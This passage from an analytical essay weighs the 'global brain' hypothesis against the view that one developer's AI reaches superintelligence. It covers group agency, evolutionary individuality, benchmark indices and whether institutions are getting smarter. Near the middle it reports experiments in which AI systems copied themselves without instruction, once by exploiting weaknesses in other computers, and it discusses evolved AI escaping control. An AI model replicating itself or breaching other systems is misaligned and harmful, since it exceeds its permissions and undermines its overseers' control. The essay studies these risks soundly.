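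In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so they are partly interpreting their own evidence. Epoch AI's result points in the same direction and comes from a different group using a different kind of test.

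The chasm fits the example of the imperfect reviewer, which also suggests how one developer might close it. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic judge of research would let developers train models directly to do better research. The AI reviewers in their study rejected the papers fairly consistently, so such a judge might be within reach. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. AI research is also easier to check than most open-ended work, because developers can eventually see whether a new training method produces a better model. Agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small models, a task where a program can score every attempt.

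Heylighen's position is therefore weak on AI research in particular. A developer might automate that research with little outside help, even if questions about economies or ecosystems remained hard. Bostrom's argument requires only automated AI research at first, because an AI that became much better at research could then collect the data it lacked.

### What would favour each route

Heylighen already accepts that computing power can achieve a lot in mathematics, so more proofs will not settle the matter. Repeating Epoch AI's test would provide better evidence. If new models regularly invented training methods as good as the best human ones, without having seen those methods, one developer's AI would be close to doing the work that Bostrom's crossover requires. The case would be stronger still if each improved model found the next improvement at least as quickly as the last model did, because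 that would mean R was not rising fast enough to cancel the extra effort.

The gap between competitors is also evidence. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and ideas spread between them through papers and employees who change jobs. If one company's internal models moved years ahead of everyone else's, that would strongly support the rival view. If the others kept catching up within months, the advance would look more like the work of an industry than of one machine, though an industry of a few firms would still not be a global brain.

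Heylighen's view would be stronger if a developer's progress slowed whenever it lost access to outside knowledge. A company could test this by continually supplying one of its research systems with new papers, users' corrections and measurements from other laboratories, while limiting an identical system to its own experiments and computers. If the isolated system fell steadily behind, wide contact with the world would matter as much as he says. If it kept up for a year or two, his argument about diminishing returns would be seriously weakened.

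Researchers could similarly test what people add by rerunning the test by Kirgis and colleagues with an expert advising the agent for an hour a day. If that hour turned rejected papers into good ones, and continued to do so with stronger models, people would still be contributing something the machines lacked. But the expert could work for the company that owns the machines. The result would support a global brain only if it also mattered that the advice came from many different people outside the company, whose knowledge no single employer could get by hiring.

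## Whether the network is one agent or many

The global brain hypothesis says that the worldwide network is, or will become, a single agent. The network could contribute a great deal to superintelligence without being one, just as the world's farms feed eight billion people without being a single farm. Critics of the single-agent view prevailed in sociology long ago, and Heylighen accepts much of their criticism.

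### The case against the comparison

In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock described humanity and its machines as a superorganism, with transport as its nervous system, libraries as its memory and the mass media as its consciousness. Heylighen instead compares transport to blood circulation and the mass media to nerves. No observation would show which of them is right, whereas an anatomist who mistook an artery for a nerve would soon discover the error.

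The comparison between a society and a body is just as loose when people draw political conclusions from it. Spencer wanted a small state, but in 1871 the biologist Thomas Huxley objected that the brain controls the muscles, so a society that resembled a body would need much more government than Spencer would accept.

Max Weber, a founder of sociology, made a more basic objection in *Economy and Society* (1922). He held that only individuals act, and that a state or a company is a pattern in their actions. He agreed that asking what a police force or a market does for the whole society can help at the start of an inquiry. But a sociologist can also find out why people act as they do, whereas a biologist can only observe what cells do.

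The people in the network have interests of their own. A liver cell gains nothing by leaving the liver, since its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. People, by contrast, have their own children, and they can resign, emigrate, strike or rebel. Heylighen concedes that humanity is less like an ant colony than like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers it highly improbable that people will come to live as ants do.

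People who depend on the network can still be in conflict with it. Almost nobody can leave the whole network, since an employee who quits one company still needs money, electricity and roads. But prisoners also depend on their prison for food and shelter, and this does not end their conflict with the people who run it.

It is also unclear where the organism ends. Heylighen defines a living system by "autopoiesis", the continual production of its own components. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term and applied it only to organisms. Their definition requires a system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Heylighen answers that global society can borrow the Earth's crust and atmosphere as its boundary, as a hermit crab borrows its shell. He also argues that only global society is closed enough to qualify, because every country imports parts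 and knowledge from others. Yet he admits that global society itself depends on organisation from outside, such as timber and fossil fuels, so he allows for degrees of autopoiesis. By that standard, a large country qualifies almost as well as the planet, and his argument supports many organisms rather than one.

The most damaging charge is that nothing could count against the claim that society is a superorganism, because a defender can reconcile it with both cooperation and conflict. A defender can interpret a trade treaty as growing integration, a trade war as instability that adds to the pressure for better control, and an invasion as a disease of the superorganism. When the reviewer Patric Hedlund cited the Yugoslav Wars against Stock's optimism, a defender could have replied that organisms fall ill too.

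Heylighen's defence is that he is asking how useful it is to model society as if it were an organism, not whether it strictly is one. A model can fail that standard by predicting less well than its rivals, and he did offer predictions, with the mixed results described earlier. But useful comparisons are easy to find, and they don't have to be literally true. Engineers, for example, describe electric current as flowing water without concluding that it is water. To find out whether the network really is one agent, we need a test that some collections of people and machines would fail. Philosophy, computer science and evolutionary biology each supply one.

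### When a group has a view of its own

Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, rejects the view that only individuals act. He defines an agent as a system that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on those preferences in light of how it represents the world. A company or a court can meet this definition if its members organise it suitably, but the shoppers in a supermarket lack the necessary organisation. Two people carrying a piano downstairs do not form a group agent, since their individual intentions explain everything that happens to the piano.

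List argues that we should take group agents seriously because economists' best theories of firms describe them as agents, and we should normally believe in the things our best theories describe. Weber could reply that calling firms agents is only convenient shorthand. An example that List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have often used is harder to dismiss.

Three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he owes damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

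| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. If the court let the votes on the contract and the breach settle the case, the builder would have to pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. The court could instead count only the votes in the last column. He would then owe nothing, but the majority's answers to the other two questions would not support that decision.

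List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. A group judging connected questions like these will sometimes reach inconsistent or incomplete judgments if it accepts any consistent set of views from its members, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To avoid this, a group has to let some of its answers depend on its other answers, so it may end up with a view that most of its members reject.

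The court's view is weakly emergent, since anyone who knew the votes and the procedure could work out the ruling. But the ruling is still the court's, and the builder who refuses to pay is defying the court rather than Judge A. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups can therefore bear responsibility that does not reduce to their members' responsibility.

As the example also illustrates, a larger system can be a group agent only if it has a way to notice when its beliefs or goals conflict and to settle the conflict on behalf of the whole.

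### Predicting the group as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, look only at behaviour. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the choices of a single rational agent with a goal. The predictions must also hold after somebody interferes with the members.

To apply this definition, one builds a detailed model that contains every member and a simple model that contains a single decision-maker in their place. A rule called τ translates events in the detailed model into events in the simple one. Another rule, ω, translates each change to the members into a change to the group. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every change y that ω covers,

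P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

Here V and P are the events and probabilities in the detailed model, and V* and P* are those in the simple one. Changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then making the matching change to the group. The group is an agent if the single decision-maker also makes the best available choice for some goal, whatever the rest of the system does.

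Defining an agent only as something that makes the best available choice for some goal would be as empty as critics say the organism comparison is. Even a brick would qualify, because it always makes the best available choice for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for one whose way of choosing changes when the rest of the system begins to work differently. They also prove that, under certain conditions, no such agent can emerge from parts that keep the same way of choosing however the rest of the system works.

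One of their examples is a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. A part called the actor picks actions, and a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high score from the critic, and the critic aims only to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward. Similarly, if a restaurant's cook cared only about the head waiter's opinion, and the head waiter cared only about guessing the diners' tastes correctly, the diners would get food they liked although neither employee was trying to please them. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one can validly summarize the actor and critic as a single agent that seeks the reward. An inspector who examined the two parts separately could miss what they were doing together, which is the danger Schneider sees in linked AI services.

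They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution but were harmed by the world's total, and each country set its pollution level by a vote. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels with a model that treated each country as a single decision-maker. When the middle preference won the vote, the model's error was 89 per cent smaller than that of a forecast of no change. When voters had to pay for the costs their votes imposed on others, the error was 95 per cent smaller. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, it was 9 per cent larger.

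This is a toy world, and choosing a citizen at random would make any forecast difficult. Still, whether a country behaved like one agent depended more on the voting rule than on agreement among its citizens.

In a small version of the same model, five such countries clearly do not form an agent that pursues its members' welfare. A country that emits q units of pollution gains 12q − q² and loses Q², where Q is the world's total, and its score is the gain minus the loss. If each country does the best it can given the others' emissions, each emits 1 unit and scores −14. If the five maximised their total score, each would emit only about 0.23 units and score about +1.4.

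But the countries' choices do maximise the sum of their gains minus the harm, with the harm counted once instead of five times. An outsider could correctly predict their emissions by treating them as one agent that cares a fifth as much about pollution as the countries together do. A group can therefore pass the causal test with a goal that none of its members holds and that leaves all of them worse off, so finding that the world is one agent in this sense would not by itself be good news.

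### What biologists would ask

Every animal descends from cells that once lived alone, so biologists have had to decide when a group of organisms becomes a single organism. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the classic criterion in 1995: before a "major transition", the parts can reproduce independently, and afterwards they can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, this suppresses differences in reproductive success among the parts and lets natural selection favour some wholes over others. In animals, cancer occurs when this suppression fails.

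Maynard Smith and Szathmáry originally included the step from primate to human societies in their list of transitions. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, later biologists objected that this step fails the criterion because the people who formed societies did not merge into a higher-level individual. A few researchers think a merger has begun. In a collection of papers introduced by *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel speculates that whole societies are gradually becoming crude organisms.

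Heylighen rejects reproduction as a test of life because a childless aunt is alive. He adds that Britain's former colonies might count as its offspring. The aunt example answers the claim that every living thing must reproduce, but the biologists' criterion is about ancestry. Her cells cooperate because, for hundreds of millions of years, cells like them could reach the next generation only together. Global society has no such history. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can act even on things that never reproduce. If so, the criterion may be too strict, but there is still only one global society for selection to act on.

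People and AI could meet the criterion more easily. Rainey imagines institutions that give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. These pairs would differ from one another, inherit traits and succeed to different degrees, so natural selection could act on the pair. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two other possibilities. AI systems that reproduced on their own could enter partnerships with people, as separate species do in a symbiosis. Or AI could remain a lasting infrastructure that does not reproduce, which broadly describes today's language models. This would change which people did well, but it would not by itself create a new individual.

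*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg compare such a union to the ancient merger of two microbes that led to complex cells. One microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position, because selection would not depend on which partner had created the other.

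Even then, the new individuals would be pairs of people and machines, or perhaps companies. Billions of them could compete with one another as people do now, and the planet would be no closer to being a single organism.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, expect evolution to produce conflict before it produces any union. They consider AI systems that make varied copies of themselves. People who choose which versions get copied are in the position of dog breeders. If the systems spread by themselves in an open environment, selection favours whatever copies itself best, and experiments with very simple digital organisms have reliably produced cheats and parasites. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that breeding may not be safe either, because domestication made animals easier to control, whereas developers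 select AI for intelligence, which may help it escape. A system does not need superior intelligence to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close this danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The three concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Copying alone does not create a lineage that adapts, so Boudry has a point about timing. If such lineages did take hold, though, the network would contain more rivals and move further from the biologists' idea of an individual until something suppressed their competition.

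### How a company, the market and the network score

Jørgensen and colleagues did not test real companies or the world economy, so the scores in this table are judgements.

| Test | A company | The world market | The whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs and goals of its own | usually passes | fails | fails, with a few exceptions |
| Behaves predictably as one agent | often passes | passes in part | no good evidence that it passes |
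| Reproduces as a unit and suppresses conflict | mostly fails | fails | fails |

A brewery's accounts and sales forecasts, for example, serve as its beliefs, and its budget sets its goals. If the sales department promises more beer than the brewery can make, a manager notices and settles the matter for the whole company. Economists can often predict how the brewery will respond to a new beer tax by assuming that it wants profit, although the prediction may fail if two directors are in conflict. It is a poor example of an evolutionary individual, because its employees have families of their own and can leave for another brewery. Rainey notes that businesses compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change this if it stored a company's routines and training in a form that people could copy to start similar companies elsewhere.

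The world market is good at removing inconsistencies in price. If copper costs much more in Shanghai than in London, traders buy it in London and sell it in Shanghai until the gap roughly equals the cost of shipping. But no comparable process reconciles the market's aims. It supplies both cigarettes and nicotine patches, and it supplies weapons to both sides of the same war. Heylighen compares the market to a control loop, which would make it something like a thermostat. List says a thermostat could count as an agent in a very basic sense, though little is gained by viewing it that way.

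The market comes closer to passing the causal test for a single product than for the economy as a whole. Under textbook conditions, the buyers and sellers of one good behave as if they were jointly maximising their total gains. But in the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that across a whole economy, even if every consumer is rational, their combined demand need not resemble that of any single rational consumer. The biologists' criterion fits the market worst of all, because a market works through competition among its parts and would no longer be a market if it suppressed that competition.

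The network contains many group agents, including companies, courts and governments. Most of what it does follows from their separate aims, so a model with one decision-maker would usually predict less than a model with many. The eradication of smallpox is the best counterexample. From 1967 the World Health Organization ran an intensified worldwide campaign with a single goal. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it, even though they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other. Health workers reported where the disease was still spreading, and vaccinators went there until no cases were left. For this purpose, the world had something close to beliefs, a goal and the means to act on them.

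Agency on a global scale seems to arise one problem at a time and to depend on an organisation built for the purpose. If governments bound themselves to a common procedure for settling conflicts between their climate, trade and security policies, and their common goals then predicted their actions better than national ones did, the network would have become much more like one agent. If the network grew steadily denser but predictions based on separate national and company interests remained better, the claim that it is one agent would have failed a fair test.

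An entity can pass one of the three tests and fail another. A company can have goals of its own without being an organism, and Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a union of people and AI could become an evolutionary individual without becoming a single mind. The first two tests matter far more to the hypothesis than the third, because a global brain would have to decide and act but need not leave descendants.

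### Whether it would feel anything

A system could pass all of these tests without having any experiences. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists, who think that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, should take group consciousness seriously. They already believe that rabbits are conscious, and they should believe the same of a friendly, talkative alien even if its head contained ten million insects instead of neurons. In that case, they can't deny that a system is conscious just because its parts are physically separate or have nervous systems of their own, and the United States seems to have the other properties that materialists look for.

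In his tentative reply, List uses integrated information theory, which Schneider also mentions. According to this theory, if a person's brain is more integrated than any group the person belongs to, the group feels nothing. Schwitzgebel finds the theory hard to accept because it implies that, in a large and complicated enough election, one extra postal ballot could end the consciousness of every voter without changing anyone's behaviour. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly even if the theory is right.

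Most versions of the global brain hypothesis do not need to settle whether a network can have subjective experience. An organisation such as the FBI can be aware of a fact, in the sense that it holds the information and can use it, whether or not it feels like anything to be the FBI. Heylighen's account of sensing, learning and deciding requires only this kind of awareness, as does Schneider's definition, but Teilhard's single centre of consciousness also requires subjective experience.

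## Are software and institutions becoming more intelligent?

The parts of the network could become more intelligent even if the whole never acts as one agent. According to the hypothesis, this is happening in software, institutions, human minds and the biosphere. The evidence is strong for software but patchy for institutions, partly because nobody can track an institution's intelligence by giving it the same test every year.

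### Putting AI models on one scale

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On an easy test, two recent models would both get nearly everything right.

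The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by merging benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams. If some pupils sat both an easy paper and a hard one, their marks show how much harder the second paper was. An examiner can then compare pupils who sat only one of the two. Epoch estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, looking for the values that best fit this rule:

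expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its score on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50 per cent on the benchmark. The slope, α, sets how quickly that benchmark score rises with capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability 14 points above that difficulty should therefore score about 75 per cent on WeirdML and 95 per cent on ARC-AGI.

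Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 points. The scale has no natural zero, so a model with 165 points is not 10 per cent more intelligent than GPT-5.

Fourteen points is also about how much the best score has risen each year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Models without the reasoning feature had improved by only 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, would have predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174. The new record is at the top of the range expected from steady progress, so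 this single score is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

Smaller models have improved too. Google's Gemma 4 31B, small enough to run on a good workstation, scored 142 in April 2026, 16 points more than GPT-4 scored three years earlier. There is good evidence for the hypothesis's claim that software is becoming more intelligent, and the improvement is fast and spans many kinds of task.

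### What the index leaves out

A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues concede that capability isn't really one quantity. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a test of fixing software bugs but worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The index probably also overstates how useful the models are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch gave AI models some of its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard it expects of employees. The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In a later round, none of the six models tested met the employee standard,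 though two of them were at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Ho and colleagues compared the index with another measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the two agreed closely. Task length is counted in the time a person would take. But that measure also comes from a set of test tasks, so it may share the same bias. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and he thinks the gap is growing. If he is right, useful intelligence is still rising, but more slowly than the charts suggest. In OpenAI's own figures, discussed earlier, its agents completed twice as large a share of some research tasks in October as in March.

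A more important limit for the global brain hypothesis is that the index compares individual models, so a higher score doesn't show that a model gained anything from being part of a network. The trend is equally consistent with Bostrom's single developer and Heylighen's worldwide system.

### When an institution gets smarter

An institution becomes more intelligent when it makes better forecasts or decisions, discovers more, or corrects its mistakes more reliably, on problems of similar difficulty. It does not become more intelligent just by growing or working faster, as when a planning office doubles its number of clerks and makes the same bad decisions in half the time.

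*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, describes a clear case from an experiment with textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants taught staff at some of the plants to record defects, maintain their looms on a schedule and track stock. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, largely with the same workers and machines. Nine years after the experiment, the researchers found that the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the comparison group. An institution can lose an ability when a manager leaves, unlike an AI model, which keeps its abilities until someone retrains or replaces it.

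Institutions use software, so it is easy to count the same gain twice. If a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays more accurately than its doctors, the software has improved, but the hospital has improved only if it acts on the better readings, for instance by calling patients back sooner.

### More papers, and perhaps harder problems

Research institutions are producing far more papers than they used to. In October 2026 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before journal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

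This growth may even make research less intelligent. The number of people who can judge a paper on number theory has surely not doubled in two years, so each paper gets less attention and good ones are easier to miss. The cap is a crude attempt at error correction because it limits careful and careless authors equally.

A longer record comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth that research produces by the number of researchers:

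research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell across the whole American economy, halving about every 13 years.

These figures may reflect harder remaining problems rather than a decline in research institutions. The Epoch index can separate a model's ability from a test's difficulty because many models take the same test. But scientists mostly solve a problem only once, so no one can measure how a laboratory from 1970 would have done on the problems of 2014.

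In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the decline itself. They followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general fall in high-quality patents. The link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If these findings are right, Bloom and his co-authors may have blamed research for a slowdown that had other causes. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, though, because firms also file them to block rivals.

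The record on error correction is just as hard to interpret. *Nature* reported that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, the most in any year until then. Most came from a single publisher, Hindawi, whose journals had accepted many fake papers. Someone eventually caught the fraud, but only after thousands of fake papers had passed peer review.

The AI proofs of 2026 could change this assessment, since they are discoveries. So far they show what software can do when a computer can check the answer. To become more intelligent, research institutions would have to get better at choosing good questions and recognising good answers in fields where no program can check them, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

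### Firms write more code than they release

Firms should see benefits from AI first in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

That last result shows that the extra code wasn't obviously bad. However, reversals only count faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The study also can't show whether the extra changes were worth making, since developers told to double their number of changes can do it by splitting each one in two.

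The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Writing code was evidently not the main thing holding these projects back. Someone still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and persuade people to use it, and a firm shows its intelligence in those steps.

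National productivity growth is also unremarkable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since the late 1940s. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, but Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to investment driven by AI infrastructure construction. Such construction adds to economic output whether or not firms make better decisions.

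Productivity is an indirect measure of how well a firm is run. A firm can raise it just by buying faster machines, and may lower it for a while by spending a year retraining staff, even if that is a wise decision. But if AI had already made American firms much better at running themselves, there would probably be more sign of it in their output per hour.

### Governments improve where they get quick feedback

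Public weather services have become measurably more intelligent. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. Much of this improvement came from better satellites and computers, but the services also had to learn how to use them.

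Aviation is a similar success. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Both the aircraft and the institutions around them improved. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators then require airlines in many countries to change their equipment or training.

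Economic forecasting has a much poorer record. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani (2018) counted 153 years of recession in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private-sector forecast made in April of the preceding year predicted only five of them. Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while economists wait years for a recession. Unlike weather forecasts, economic forecasts can also change the outcome, because businesses and central banks react to them. Institutions, like AI models, seem to improve fastest when they can quickly see whether they were right.

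Broad measures of government don't show a general rise. The World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness, which combines surveys and expert ratings, long set the world average at zero in every year, so it could show that one country had overtaken another but not that governments everywhere were getting better or worse. The V-Dem Institute measures democracy on a scale that does allow comparison over time. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic.

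Free elections and a free press help expose mistakes and remove the people who made them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because its rulers hear about hunger early and lose office if they ignore it. A government that jails journalists usually becomes less able to learn that a policy is failing. Democracy is not the same as competence, however, and Singapore's government ranks far higher on effectiveness than on democracy.

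Countries acting together can be very slow. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. According to The Science Diplomat, that agreement took 13 years of discussion. Over the same period, software went from labelling photographs to proving famous conjectures. Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

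It also took thirteen years to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to a treaty. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their paper on chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on production, in 1987. The comparison is a little unfair, since manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas some governments expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars. The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules on these weapons, and each may have been pursuing its own aims intelligently, which suggests that intelligent parts don't necessarily add up to an intelligent whole.

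### The argument from electricity

A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that it is too early to judge, because institutions take a long time to make use of a general-purpose technology. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives the classic example of factory electrification. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach about half until around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the next decade.

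The delay occurred because many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. This saved little, and the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. A company that gives its programmers AI but keeps the same procedure for approving and releasing code is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept the shafts.

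*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) adds that official statistics miss much of what firms invest in reorganising and training. These statistics can therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

This is a good reply for firms, because it explains why coding activity has risen so much more than releases and predicts that the gap will narrow as companies change how they work. The wait may also be shorter than it was with electricity, since software needs no new wiring and near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to data cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If releases and downloads still lag far behind coding activity in the early 2030s, the comparison with electricity will no longer be a convincing explanation.

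The reply is weaker for research, where the main shortage is attention from people who can judge new work. That shortage gets worse as AI produces more papers. Better automatic reviewers could relieve it, but until they do, faster adoption of AI will add to the backlog of papers awaiting review.

The comparison with factories adopting electricity is weakest for governments. Factories that rearranged their machines well could undersell those that didn't, so the better method spread. But a government that learns badly can stay in power for decades, particularly if it controls the courts and the press. Governments have also used computers since the 1950s and the Internet since the 1990s, about as long as factories needed to adopt electricity. Some agencies have used them to become much better at particular jobs, but the broader indices don't show that governing as a whole has improved.

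## Are human minds and the biosphere becoming more intelligent?

Whether people are becoming more intelligent depends partly on whether we count their tools. A shopkeeper who has never learned Polish can use an AI model to write a good letter in Polish to a supplier in Kraków. That gain belongs to the software, which is already counted separately in the hypothesis. To find out whether human minds are improving too, we first have to look at what people can do without such tools.

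### A century of IQ scores

For most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on intelligence tests than the one before. The researcher James Flynn documented this rise, now called the Flynn effect, in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, puts it at about three IQ points a decade.

At that rate, the average person of the 1920s would have had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. People in the 1920s ran railways and designed aircraft, so the tests must partly measure something narrower than intelligence. Flynn thought that schooling and modern jobs had trained people to sort things into categories and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward. The gains also differed greatly from one part of the test to another in *To g or Not to g?*, which uses tests of 1,187 children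 between 1957 and 1999.

More recently, scores have fallen in several countries, including at least seven in Europe. Some researchers suspected a genetic cause. They argued that average ability would fall if less able parents had more children, and that better schools and nutrition might have hidden this decline for decades.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the intelligence test scores of most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, taken at conscription. Average scores rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. The researchers also compared brothers. Full brothers have the same two parents, and younger brothers don't systematically inherit worse genes than older ones, so a genetic decline should appear between families but not within them. Both the rise and the fall appeared within families.

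The result depends on statistical adjustments. In a simpler comparison, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) found a much smaller decline among brothers than between families. The two declines matched only after the researchers adjusted for changes in how families raise later-born sons, the tendency of very high scorers to have brothers nearer the average, and a growing number of men with no score, who tended to have low-scoring brothers. The study is good evidence that something in the environment caused the fall, but it doesn't identify what.

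The decline may reflect a change in the skills people practise. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell most sharply, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two explanations: people now rely on digital tools for calculation, and the vocabulary test has become dated. If so, part of the decline comes from a fault in the test, and part is a real loss of a skill that most people rarely need.

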